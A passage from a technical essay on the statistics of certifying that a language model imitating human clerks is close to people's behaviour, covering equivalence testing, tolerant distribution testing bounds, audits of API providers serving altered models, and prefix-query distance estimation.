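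A larger collection of published evaluations shows how much the result depends on the burden of proof. Singh examined 309 comparisons between compressed and original versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Only 6.1% showed a significant difference, so a reader who takes "no significant difference" to mean equivalence would pass about 94%. But only 17.2% passed TOST with a margin of 2 points. Most of the rest were too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

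Certifying that two distributions are close requires showing that the distance between them is small. Even a pass on an accuracy test would provide little evidence of that, because accuracy measures only how often a model answers correctly, and two models can match on that while differing in other ways. In the full collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two models got different problems right.

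### When acceptance is evidence

The identity and closeness testers of the previous section avoid the flaw of the significance test if they receive their full number of samples, even though they also begin with the possibility that two distributions are equal. Their guarantee then covers every ε-far pair, while an ordinary significance test has no such guarantee.

The voucher-code example shows why the inspector needs the full number of receipts. With 100,000 receipts and a cut-off at 5,100 repeats, a fair machine passes about 92% of the time, and one of Paninski's lopsided machines, at distance 0.1, passes about 8% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass makes the fair machine about eleven times as likely as the lopsided one. With 10,000 receipts and a cut-off at 51 repeats, the fair machine passes about 59% of the time and the lopsided one about 48%, so a pass makes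 the fair machine only about 1.2 times as likely.

A tester that accepts ε-far pairs at most 5% of the time gives the same protection as an equivalence test with margin ε and a 5% error rate, so a certificate based on its verdict is sound. Because it protects against every way two distributions can be far apart, it needs 100,000 samples or more for a million outcomes. TOST needs only a few thousand to test one accuracy figure for equivalence.

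The tester's weakness is completeness, because only exact equality guarantees acceptance. Its verdicts on distributions that are close but not equal can be quite arbitrary. Imagine a voucher machine that prints one particular code on 1% of receipts and is otherwise fair. Its distance from uniform is 0.01, a tenth of the distance the inspector cares about. In 100,000 receipts that code appears about 1,000 times and alone produces about 500,000 repeats, roughly a hundred times the cut-off, so the inspector always rejects the machine. Another machine is at distance 0.05, five times as far from uniform, but spreads its deviations evenly over all the codes. It averages 5,050 repeats and passes about three times in four.

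An imitator that uses one stock reply slightly too often is in the same position as the first machine. Every imitator will have some flaw of this kind, because training on a finite amount of human data won't reproduce people's probabilities exactly. Even two copies of one model may not match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through the same software 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token, and got 80 different outputs. Small changes in the order of the arithmetic alter how the computer rounds its results, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

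### Auditing the models that providers serve

Both problems, weak acceptance and over-strict equality, arise in audits of companies that run open models for paying users. Such a company can save money by secretly compressing the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting this as a closeness problem. An auditor collects completions from the official weights and from the company's service (its endpoint), then tests whether the two distributions are equal.

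Their test compares completions in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It rejects equality if completions from the same source agree clearly more often than completions from different sources. Counting only completions that match from beginning to end would give the repeats and matches described earlier. But long completions seldom repeat exactly, so a small sample might contain no full matches, and the test therefore counts partial ones. In simulations with 250 completions from each source, spread over 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It also did better than the divided sum that Chan and colleagues analysed.

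In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models. The test flagged 11.

The audit did not show that the other 20 endpoints were equal to the official weights. In simulations, the test was far less likely to detect the difference between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. This didn't matter in the audit, which accepted either precision as legitimate. However, the audit flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both versions, a rule that Gao and colleagues acknowledge can reduce power. They also had to compare characters instead of tokens, which weakened the test further. They ran each test ten times and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the runs rejected equality. If a single run had a 30% chance of detecting some alteration, the endpoint would have gone unflagged about 85% of the time.

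More samples would not have fully solved the problem, because the partial-match count depends only on how often each character appears at each position. Two sources that agree on these frequencies but combine the characters differently get the same score as two identical sources, however many completions the auditor collects. Passing the test therefore does not bound the total variation distance at any sample size, though the test works well for detecting differences and each audit cost less than a dollar.

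Later audits still flag services that seem to differ from the original model, but they use different criteria. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) still tests for equality but needs only one response per prompt from the company, which it ranks against many responses from a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the verdict of equal or different with a scale that included their own copies of the model at different levels of compression. In November 2025 they used it to check five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens from each. One service scored close to the uncompressed copy and another close to the 8-bit copy, which matched what those companies advertised. The other three scored further away. Two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap, so their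 high scores weren't evidence of a worse model.

In their main experiments, Karvonen and colleagues set the alarm threshold from the variation among honest installations on different hardware. Two papers from 2026 also account for honest variation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an audit that detects a small change of temperature no better than chance, and the paper presents this as a strength because an honest provider may make such a change. Whether the audit detects compression depends on the model and the prompts. *API-TAIL* checks the validity of its tests on 26 honest endpoints before using the tests to look for substituted models.

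An experiment by Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, shows why a test should allow such variation. They asked a Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then whether "R.A. Fisher" was "a great man". Over 168,700 answers to each question, the model said yes 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second, and a test of equality rejected decisively. The punctuation may not explain the whole difference, since the wording also changed, but most users would regard the two questions as the same. Acharyya and colleagues therefore test a wider hypothesis than equality. The user supplies a set of phrasings that ought to be interchangeable, and the test rejects only if the new question's rate of yes answers is too far from the rate for every phrasing in the set.

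A wider null hypothesis improves completeness, because harmless differences no longer trigger a rejection. But the burden of proof still falls on whoever claims there is a difference. With only a handful of answers, the test will rarely find one, and almost any question will pass as equivalent. TOST also tolerates small differences, but it requires the applicant to prove that they are small. An audit that adopts the tolerance without that requirement becomes easier to pass.

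### Who sets the margin

Mathematics can't determine how large a difference is acceptable. Schuirmann says the limits should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" The usual limits of 80% and 125% reflect a judgement that a change of about a fifth in the amount absorbed rarely matters to a patient. European regulators narrow them for drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous. The margin for a model that imitates people could also be based on the harm a difference would cause.

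Someone also has to decide what the margin applies to. The standard rule for drugs compares averages, and two products can have the same average although one of them varies wildly from patient to patient. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration described a broader criterion, population bioequivalence, which also compares the spread. Working with logarithms of the blood measurements, it calculates

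((difference in averages)² + variance of the copy − variance of the original) / variance of the original,

with a fixed minimum for the denominator, and requires the result to stay below a set limit.

This is closer to what an imitator needs, but a copy scores better on this formula if it varies less than the original, which makes sense for pills. Suppose the lengths of the clerks' emails have a standard deviation of 40 words and the imitator's only 10, and the averages are 20 words apart. The result is (400 + 100 − 1,600)/1,600, or about −0.69, which passes any positive limit, even though the total variation distance between the lengths is about 0.62 if both follow bell curves. Too little variety is a realistic fault. One of the services that Gao and colleagues flagged appeared to give less varied completions than the official weights.

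The European Food Safety Authority instead bases the margin for genetically modified crops on variation that people already accept. An applicant grows the modified plant alongside its conventional counterpart and several commercial varieties that people already eat. One test checks for differences between the modified plant and its counterpart. A second test reverses the burden of proof, so the applicant must show that the plant's composition lies within limits calculated from the variation among the commercial varieties. A modified maize can therefore have a detectably different protein content from its counterpart and still count as equivalent to maize in general.

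For a single behaviour, it seems reasonable to judge an imitator against the variation between people. If individual clerks offer store credit in anywhere from 15% to 45% of cases, and the shop accepts this variation, it has little reason to fail an imitator that offers credit in 33%.

Basing the margin on how much people differ works much less well for whole distributions of text. Two people who write long emails will almost never produce the same one, so the total variation distance between their individual distributions can be close to 1. A margin that large would accept almost any model. Variation in one behaviour also doesn't justify tolerance in another. Clerks differ a lot in how generous they are, but none of them deletes the customer database, and a margin based on that variation could permit a model that sometimes does. If we set a separate margin for deleting the database, natural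 variation suggests zero, which no finite sample can certify.

The comparison with crops also fails because the range of human behaviour includes fraud and violence, whereas the commercial varieties all have a record of safe consumption. That record gives some reason to think a new plant within their range is safe too. A margin based on people would have to come from a selected group whose conduct the certifier is willing to accept in a machine.

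An old objection to equivalence tests is that applicants can choose the margin that suits them, and selection makes it relevant again. The developer with 1,000 maths problems had no chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 4 points, about 945 problems would give it an 80% chance, with no improvement to either model. The choice of margin also changed the verdicts in Singh's audit. At one stage, the audit used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and five claims fell short of the required sample size. With a uniform margin of 2 points, only one did. Singh withdrew the earlier version because the reported differences were results that nobody had adopted as limits.

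Margins based on natural variation can be manipulated in the same way, since whoever chooses the reference group also determines how wide the margin is. A developer could recruit more varied demonstrators and get a wider margin for the same model. Making applicants declare the margin before they see the data stops them from fitting it to the result, but they can still declare a generous one. Drug regulators deal with this by setting the margin themselves and applying it to every company that wants to sell a copy of a drug.

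## What does it cost to certify a model that is near but not identical?

A developer whose imitator lies at distance 0.01 from the clerks needs a test that will pass it and will still fail an imitator at distance 0.1. Tolerant testing is the task of building such a test. The tester gets two thresholds, ε₁ and a larger ε₂, and has to keep two promises:

- if the total variation distance is at most ε₁, accept with probability at least 2/3;
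- if the distance is at least ε₂, reject with probability at least 2/3.

When the distance is between the thresholds, the test may either accept or reject. Setting ε₁ to zero gives the ordinary identity or closeness test, which no trained model is guaranteed to pass.

Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, credit the idea of tolerant testing to Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, who defined it in 2006 for testing mathematical objects in general. Statisticians developed the idea separately. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, trace the statistical work to Ingster in 2001 and give particle physics as a current use. Physicists compare collider data with the predictions of the Standard Model, but they get those predictions from simulators that are slightly wrong. With enough data, physicists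 using an exact test would mistake the simulator's error for a discovery.

A tolerant tester whose two error rates are both 5% is also an equivalence test with margin ε₂, and it passes every model within ε₁ at least 95% of the time, whatever form the model's errors take. The order of the number of samples needed therefore rises because the test must tolerate small differences, not because the burden of proof is reversed.

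### The bill for a million outcomes

With ε₁ at zero and a known reference, the number of samples needed grows as √n. Valiant and Valiant proved that it grows as n/log n when ε₁ is half of ε₂. Anyone who can estimate the distance to within ε₂/4 can run this test by accepting whenever the estimate is below three quarters of ε₂, and the proof shows that no other method needs substantially fewer samples. Learning the whole distribution takes on the order of n samples, so testing saves only a factor of log n, about 14 for a million outcomes.

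Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, for any property that doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes, such as uniformity, adding tolerance at most squares the number of samples a test needs, apart from logarithmic factors. An increase from √n to n is therefore close to the largest possible for such a property.

For a long time nobody knew what happened between the extremes. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain, Kamath and Li showed that the cost is the ordinary cost plus a tolerance term T:

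- known reference: √n/ε₂² + T
- both distributions unknown: max(n^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3), √n/ε₂²) + T

The tolerance term is the same in both cases. It is at most n · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂², and at least that number divided by log n. The original thresholds are in ℓ1 distance, which changes only the constants. The table gives the results for a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.1, using natural logarithms and dropping constants.

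| Tolerated distance (ε₁) | Tolerance term | Total, known reference | Total, both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.001 | 7,200 to 100,000 | 107,000 to 200,000 | 223,000 to 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 72,000 to 1 million | 172,000 to 1.1 million | 288,000 to 1.2 million |
| 0.05 | 1.8 to 25 million | 1.9 to 25.1 million | 2.0 to 25.2 million |

Tolerating a distance of 0.001 is almost free. Tolerating 0.05 multiplies the cost of an identity test by somewhere between 19 and 251.

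The ranges reflect the missing factor of log n, which nobody has settled for intermediate values of ε₁. In the last row, though, the lower figure has the right order. The paper's algorithm is proven to work only when ε₁ is below some unspecified fraction of ε₂, but when the thresholds are as close as they are in that row, older methods of estimating the distance succeed with about n/(ε₂² log n) samples, which matches the lower bound.

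When the reference distribution is known, a test can tolerate a difference up to the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^(1/4) without extra samples, where n is the number of outcomes. For a million outcomes, that tolerance is 0.001, ten times what the usual repeat-based tests were known to have. But it shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. For a trillion outcomes it is one in a million, and a developer who could bring a model that close to people would have little need for the certificate.

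Tolerance also removes most of the benefit of knowing the reference. For a trillion outcomes at ε₂ = 0.1, having the model's list of probabilities cuts the number of samples an exact test needs by a factor of about 22. With ε₁ at 0.05, the test needs at least 900 billion samples with or without the list, and using the model as the known reference barely reduces the number needed. This lower bound holds even when the model is completely known, so even unlimited model replies can't reduce the number of human replies below it.

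### Two machines that produce the same repeats

Canonne and his co-authors were surprised to find that the number of samples needed depends on ρ = ε₁/ε₂² rather than on ε₁/ε₂, the ratio of the two thresholds, which seems the more natural quantity. Halving both thresholds leaves ε₁/ε₂ unchanged but doubles ρ, which quadruples the tolerance term once ρ is above 1.

Two voucher machines show where the square comes from. Each is meant to print a million codes, and an inspector collects 100,000 receipts from each. The first machine never prints 20,000 of the codes, prints another 20,000 twice as often as it should, and prints the remaining 960,000 as often as it should. The second prints half of the codes 20% too often and the other half 20% too rarely.

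| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Expected pairs of receipts that match | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Expected groups of three that match | 187 | 187 |
| Expected groups of four that match | 5.3 | 5.2 |

A tester with ε₁ = 0.02 and ε₂ = 0.1 has to accept the first machine and reject the second. But the inspector doesn't know which codes either machine favours, so she can only go by how often codes repeat, and the machines hardly differ in that. The number of matching groups of four varies by chance by more than 2, so she can't detect a difference of less than 0.2 between the machines. She would need several hundred thousand receipts before counting those groups helped her tell the machines apart.

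The numbers agree because the expected number of matching pairs depends only on the average of the squared probabilities, the expected number of matching triples only on the average of the cubes, and so on. These averages are the moments of the list of probabilities. The two machines have the same first three moments and differ only from the fourth moment on.

Now let D be the relative size of the first machine's errors, which is 1 here because its faulty codes are off by 100%. Its few large errors add 2ε₁D to the average squared probability, measured in units where a fair machine has an average of 1. The second machine's many small errors add (2ε₂)². The two are equal when

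ε₁ = 2ε₂²/D.

ε₂ is squared because the far machine spreads its errors thinly over all the codes, and squaring makes small errors tiny. The close machine concentrates its errors, so ε₁ is not squared.

How large D can be depends on the number of samples m. If m is smaller than n, a typical code appears less than once, and even a code n/m times as common as the average appears only about once. Errors of that size can go undetected, so D can be about n/m. Putting this into the equation gives m on the order of nρ, which is one part of the tolerance term. If m is larger than n, each code appears about m/n times, with random variation of about the square root of that. Only relative errors up to about √(n/m) can then go undetected, so D can be about √(n/m), and the equation gives the other part of the tolerance term, m on the order of nρ².

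This sketch leaves out logarithms. When D is large, the machines would differ in their third moments, and the inspector could use that difference to tell them apart. The real proof therefore uses two families of distributions, one close to uniform and one far from it, that agree on roughly the first log n moments. Samples from the two families then look alike to any tester, even one that considers every pattern of repeats at once.

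Canonne and his co-authors turned the question of how far apart two such families can be into one about polynomials. Distance is an average of absolute values, and the graph of an absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Low-degree polynomials are too smooth to follow that corner closely. If one could, the moments would be enough to estimate the distance. Earlier lower bounds used the same idea for the case where ε₁ and ε₂ differ by a constant factor. For general thresholds, the hard part was proving that no low-degree polynomial fits between two V-shaped curves of different steepness.

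### One stock phrase should not fail a good model

The algorithm in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* starts from the familiar sum of (X − Y)² − X − Y over all outcomes, where X and Y count how often an outcome appears in each of the two samples. This sum squares the difference, so it heavily penalizes a model for overusing one stock phrase. Dividing each term by X + Y, as Chan and colleagues did, doesn't fully fix this.

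When there are more samples than outcomes, the new test divides each term by the largest of three numbers:

- |X′ − Y′| / √(m/n)
- (X′ + Y′) / (m/n)
- 1

X′ and Y′ are counts from a separate batch of samples, so a chance fluctuation in one batch doesn't affect both the term and its divisor. The second number serves the same purpose as X + Y in the older test. The first number is new and grows with the difference, so an outcome with a very large difference adds to the total in proportion to that difference instead of its square.

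Take 25 million receipts from each of two faulty machines, and compare them with 25 million codes that a computer draws from the uniform list. One machine prints a single code on 5% of receipts and is otherwise fair, which puts it at distance 0.05. The other is the machine from before that prints half the codes too often and half too rarely, at distance 0.10. The averages come out approximately as follows:

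| Sum | One code on 5% of receipts (distance 0.05) | Small errors everywhere (distance 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.6 trillion | 25 million |
| Divided by X + Y | 1.3 million | 500,000 |
| Rescaled by the new rule | 7 million | 12 million |

The two machines are in the right order only in the last row. Collecting more receipts would not correct the order in the middle row, because both totals there grow in proportion to the sample and the closer machine's total stays larger. Under the new rule, the second machine's total grows faster and exceeds the first's at about 6 million receipts.

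When there are fewer samples than outcomes, the test doesn't need the first number and divides by the larger of X′ + Y′ and 1. A close pair can then raise the total to at most about mε₁, while a far pair raises it to at least about m²ε₂²/n. The lower bound for far pairs exceeds the upper bound for close pairs once m exceeds nε₁/ε₂², which is again nρ.

The tester does not need ε₁ as an input, because its cut-off depends only on ε₂ and the sample size. If a developer fixes ε₂ in advance and then gathers more human data, the same procedure is sure to pass models over a wider range of distances, without weakening the guarantee against far ones.

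Squaring causes the same trouble in a simpler setting. Kania and colleagues studied a tester who sees n numbers, each with bell-curve noise, and must decide whether the true values are all zero or differ from zero by a large total amount. The classical χ² test adds up the squares of the numbers. A test that adds up their absolute values is just as good at detecting a large difference, and it tolerates deviations n^(1/4) times as large before it loses that power, or about 32 times for a million numbers. They suggest that people have avoided this test for exact testing because the absolute value isn't smooth, which makes the test harder to analyse.

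### Cheaper kinds of closeness

Tolerating small differences in total variation takes many samples. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, asked whether a tester could instead tolerate small differences under another distance while still rejecting everything far away in total variation. The distances they considered include χ²-divergence and Hellinger distance. The χ²-divergence divides the squared difference in probability for each outcome by the reference probability and adds up the results. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities and gives more weight than total variation does to differences among rare outcomes.

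The table shows how many samples a test needs to accept every pair that is close by the row's definition and reject every pair at total variation distance ε or more. The n/log n entries apply when ε is fixed, at 0.1 for example, and n grows.

| What the tester must accept | Known reference | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distributions | √n/ε² | max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²) |
| ℓ2 distance at most ε/√n | √n/ε² | max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²) |
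| χ²-divergence at most ε²/4 | √n/ε² | n/log n |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most ε²/4 | n/log n | n/log n |
| Hellinger distance at most ε/(2√2) | n/log n | n/log n |
| Total variation distance at most ε/2 | n/log n | n/log n |

With a known reference, a test can tolerate some χ²-divergence without needing extra replies, and this tolerance covers some models that are not especially close in total variation. If people's probability for every reply is within 5% of the model's, in relative terms, the χ²-divergence is at most 0.0025, which is exactly the limit for ε = 0.1. The total variation distance could be as much as 0.025. A test that had to accept everything within 0.025 in total variation would need between 450,000 and 6 million extra replies, while the test that tolerates χ²-divergence still needs only about 100,000.

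But the model has to get rare replies right too. If people send some reply 1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000, that reply alone adds about 10 to the χ² divergence, four thousand times the limit, but only 0.01 to the differences summed in total variation. Models tend to make both this kind of error and small proportional ones, so χ² tolerance that needs no extra samples helps a developer somewhat but doesn't replace tolerance in total variation.

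When the reference is uniform, this tolerance requires no extra samples, because the χ²-divergence is then the relative surplus of matching pairs, which the inspector already counts. The two machines with 5,200 expected matches have the same divergence, 0.04, so a tester whose tolerance is measured by χ²-divergence never has to distinguish them.

An auditor who can't read the model's list loses this option. When both distributions are unknown, even χ² tolerance requires on the order of n/log n samples, and ℓ2 is the only distance in the table for which tolerance requires no extra samples. With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, this narrow tolerance covers small errors spread over all the replies, but not an error of more than one in ten thousand in a single reply's probability.

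Daskalakis and colleagues were a little surprised that the number of samples needed jumps between χ² and Kullback-Leibler divergence, since the two nearly agree when the distributions are very close.

They also varied which distance the tester has to detect. With a known reference, it can detect a large Hellinger distance using the same √n/ε² samples, which is useful for safety. If an imitator puts 1% of its probability on something people never do and is otherwise faithful, its total variation distance from people is only 0.01, but its Hellinger distance is 0.07, which is where this test begins to reject at ε = 0.1. When both distributions are unknown, the same protection requires about 3.2 million samples instead of 100,000, even if only an exact copy has to pass.

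No fixed number of samples is enough to detect a large Kullback-Leibler divergence in general. Suppose a model always sends the same reply, and clerks either do the same or depart from it once in a billion emails. In the second case the divergence, averaged over what the clerks do, is infinite, but it would take about a billion emails to notice, and rarer departures would take even more. The same problem arises if the clerks always send the same reply and the model occasionally departs from it. An auditor therefore can't use samples alone to bound the divergence averaged over the model's outputs, which is the bound that would rule out acts people never commit.

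### Are real distributions easier?

All the figures for a million outcomes assume a uniform reference distribution, which is the hardest case. Neither people nor any model worth certifying would choose evenly among a million replies, so real data might require far fewer samples.

*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* includes a version of the theorem for each particular reference. It first leaves out the rarest outcomes, up to a total probability proportional to ε₂. Apart from factors logarithmic in n, the cost is then

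A/ε₂² + B·ρ² + C·ρ.

A is the same quantity that governs the number of samples needed for exact testing against a particular reference. B is the square of the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, and it measures how hard the distribution is to learn. C is the number of outcomes that remain. For the uniform distribution, A is about √n while B and C are both about n, which recovers the general result.

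The two uneven models from the discussion of exact testing show how much this can matter. Each has a million possible replies, of which 1,000 are common. The thresholds are again 0.05 and 0.1, so ρ is 5. The last column is the sum of B·ρ² and C·ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Model | Exact test | B | C | Added by tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 30 million |
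| 90% on common replies | 16,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 7 million |
| 99.5% on common replies | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

For the second model, the objection is only partly right. A tolerant test needs about a quarter as many human replies as in the uniform case, but the number needed for an exact test falls by a larger factor. Most of the tolerant test's total now comes from C, which counts every remaining rare reply in full, however improbable it is. The third model's rare replies together fall below the cut, so they drop out of the calculation. A company could collect 30,000 human replies.

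These figures are rougher than the earlier ones. The theorem's algorithm works only if ε₁ is smaller than about ε₂/log(n/ε₂), which is 0.006 here, ignoring an unspecified constant. At ε₁ = 0.05 the formula is therefore a lower bound, and the logarithmic factors it omits could raise or lower the figures.

An auditor can also use concentration more directly, and with any tolerance, by learning the distribution. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that if nearly all of a distribution's probability lies on some small set of outcomes, a number of samples proportional to the size of that set is enough to learn the distribution approximately. The learner doesn't need to know the set or even its size, because the procedure adapts as the samples come in. If nearly all of the clerks' emails were one of 1,000 standard replies, an auditor could learn their distribution to within 0.1 from about 100,000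 emails, ignoring constant factors, and then compare it with as many models as she liked. If 10% of what they write were spread over hundreds of thousands of other replies, she would have to learn those too, and would again need tens of millions of emails.

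## How does the cost grow when each sample is a long text?

A million possible replies would be plenty for a shop that answers from a list of stock emails. It is far too few for emails that clerks write themselves. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Meta's Llama 3 models choose each one from a vocabulary of V = 128,256. For an email of L = 250 tokens, or about 190 English words, the number of possible outcomes is

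n = V^L = 128,256^250, or about 10^1277.

Testing requires a number of samples that grows with √n, whereas for learning it grows with n, but for long texts even √n is too large. Here √n is about 10^638, so an identity test at ε = 0.1 needs more than 10^640 human emails, even if the tester knows everything about the model. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A smaller vocabulary doesn't make the test practical either. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, note that testing texts of L tokens takes at least on the order of 2^(L/2) samples even when every token is a 0 or a 1, which is about 4 × 10^37 for 250 tokens.

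### Most of those texts are gibberish

The worst case assumes that every string of tokens is equally likely, which isn't true of human writing. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. A text of 250 tokens has roughly 1,000 characters, so writing one is like picking from between 10^181 and 10^391 equally likely texts. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the worst case's 10^1277, but the square root of the lower one is still about 10^90. The effective number of texts also grows exponentially with length, so doubling the length squares it.

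Text from a model can be more predictable than that. Price and colleagues recorded the probability of each token that Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, chose while writing 500-token answers. The average was 0.54 for a story and 0.70 for a piece of code. This average is also the chance that two independent draws of the next token agree. If the positions in a text were independent of each other, two 250-token stories would be identical about once in 10^67 pairs, and a tester would need more than 10^33 stories, or more than 10^19 programs of the same length, to expect a single repeat.

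### Asking for probabilities

Counting repeats is an indirect way to estimate how probable a text is. Suppose instead that the tester can look up the exact probability that each source produces any given text. The tester draws a text from the first source. If the text is at least as probable under the second source, it scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the fraction by which the second probability falls short of the first. The expected score is the total variation distance between the two sources.

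In the refund example, half of the clerks' replies are refusals. Each refusal scores 0.2, because the imitator's refusal rate of 0.40 is a fifth lower than the clerks' 0.50. The 5% of replies in which clerks pass the request to a manager score 1, and everything else scores 0. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, as before.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so the average converges equally fast whether there are four possible replies or 10^1277 possible texts. Estimating the distance to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² texts, and about 150 are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence. The estimate can also serve as a tolerant test. Telling a distance of 0.05 from one of 0.1 takes about 2,400 texts, whereas with samples alone the number needed grows almost in proportion to n.

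The method, which Canonne and Rubinfeld introduced in 2014, needs probabilities from both sources. If only the model's probabilities are available, the task is ordinary identity testing and the number of samples needed returns to √n.

### Asking for the next token

Language models normally give a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. With prefix access, the tester fixes the beginning of a text, its prefix, and asks a source for the next token as many times as she likes. Price and colleagues work out how many queries it takes to estimate the distance under three versions of this access.

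In the weakest version, the source returns only a token. The tester draws a whole text from one of the two sources, chosen by a coin toss. At each of the text's L prefixes, she samples the next token many times from both sources. For each source, the share of samples that match the token in the text estimates that token's probability, and the product of these shares estimates the probability of the whole text. The text's score is the absolute difference between the two sources' estimates divided by their sum. With exact probabilities, the average score is again the total variation distance.

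Errors in the estimates for a text's L tokens compound when the estimates are multiplied. Let K be the largest number of different tokens that either source might produce next. Each position needs on the order of LK answers for the product to be useful, so a rough score for one text takes on the order of L²K answers. A score accurate to within ε takes 1/ε² times as many, and the tester has to average the scores of about 1/ε² texts, so the obvious procedure takes on the order of L²K/ε⁴ answers.

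A technique called multilevel Monte Carlo removes two of those powers of ε. The tester gives a large number of texts a rough score. She then scores a few of them both roughly and precisely and uses the average difference to correct the rough result. Since the two scores of one text are usually similar, their difference varies little and a few texts are enough. With several levels of precision, the total falls to about

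L²K/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. For L = 250, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 125 million answers instead of 12.5 billion. The best earlier method, by Meel, Kumar and Pote, needed L³V/ε⁵, or about 2 × 10^17 with the Llama vocabulary. Nobody knows whether 125 million is close to the true cost, because the proven minimum, LK/(ε² log K), is only about 170,000.

A stronger version of prefix access returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The tester can then multiply these exact probabilities and use the earlier 1/ε² method. Each text takes on the order of L queries, so the total is on the order of L/ε², which is 25,000 in the example and does not depend on K. With constants included, the paper's algorithm uses 112,500 queries for 90% confidence.

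No method can do substantially better. The proof uses a pair of models that differ only at the last token of certain texts. To find out whether they differ for a given opening, a tester has to follow a hidden path almost to the end, which takes about L queries. Estimating to within ε how often they differ requires checking about 1/ε² openings this way.

Real systems report probabilities that vary slightly, because the order of the arithmetic depends on what else the computer is processing. If σ is the typical relative error of a single report, the cost is about (L + L²σ²)/ε², again apart from logarithmic factors. This formula also covers the other two versions. With σ = 0 it gives L/ε². A source that returns only a token is equivalent to an extremely noisy report that assigns probability 1 to that token and 0 to all others. Then σ² can be nearly K, which gives L²K/ε².

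| What the tester gets | Order of the cost | L = 250, K = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human texts, with the model fully known | √n/ε² | more than 10^640 |
| Exact probabilities of whole texts from both sources | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Next tokens from both | L²K/ε² | 125 million |
| Next-token probabilities from both | L/ε² | 25,000 |
| The same with 2% noise | (L + L²σ²)/ε² | 27,500 |

The first row is for a vocabulary of 128,256 and covers only a test for exact equality. The other rows are for estimating the distance. Even if each position allowed only 20 tokens, there would be about 10^325 possible texts.

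### One model on two engines

Price and colleagues applied their method to vLLM and SGLang, two engines for running language models. Both ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B and sampled each token from the 20 most probable. Each generated 512 stories, 500 tokens long, about a robot learning to paint. The estimated distance between the two engines was 0.586, so someone shown a single story could in principle identify the engine 79% of the time.

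About half of that distance came from stories containing a token that one engine had ranked outside its top 20 and so would never have produced at that point. The rest came from small differences in probability that added up over hundreds of tokens. Choosing from the top 5 raised the distance to 0.86, and choosing from the top 100 lowered it to 0.45. Requesting code instead of a story gave a distance of 0.37. The distance also grew with the length of the text.

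Suppose a developer has a certificate with ε = 0.1 for the model on the first engine, and moves the same weights to the second. The certificate no longer applies, because the new outputs are several times ε away from the old ones. For texts of this length, total variation distance depends on the whole installation, including how many requests the computer handles at once.

Noise was a smaller problem. It ranged from 0.03% to 1.9% in these measurements, and for 250 tokens it starts to dominate the cost only above about 6%. But ignoring the noise makes the estimated distance too high, so a model appears to differ from itself until the tester averages repeated reports.

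The engines' built-in functions for scoring a finished text, which use a different code path from text generation, caused more trouble. SGLang's function assigned probability zero to 37% of the stories SGLang had generated. Price and colleagues therefore made each engine retrace every story token by token and recorded the probabilities it computed. A developer who wants a model's probabilities for human emails would have to do the same.

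They also tried to measure the distance from next tokens alone. In a typical story, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so it takes more than a thousand draws at that position, on average, to see the token again. A straightforward estimate recovered only a small part of the distance, even with 250,000 draws per story.

### What people can be asked

A clerk can't say that she would have written a particular email with probability 10^-150, and she can't give the probabilities of her next word. Asking her to continue the same sentence twice doesn't produce independent draws, because she remembers her first attempt.

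Different people can continue the same prefix, though. If a thousand clerks each read the opening of an email and add one word, their answers are samples of the next token, provided they continue it the way people who would really have written that opening would. So with people, a tester can hope for only the weakest version of prefix access.

The model's probabilities can still be computed exactly. Price and colleagues show that the error in a text's score is the sum of a model term and a human term, and exact probabilities remove only the model term. The bound of L²K/ε² human answers therefore still applies. They cite an earlier bound for one known and one sampled distribution, L²V/ε⁴, which comes to 80 trillion in the example. At ten seconds each, 125 million answers would take about 170 working years. A large company could pay for that, but it would cover only emails written in one situation.

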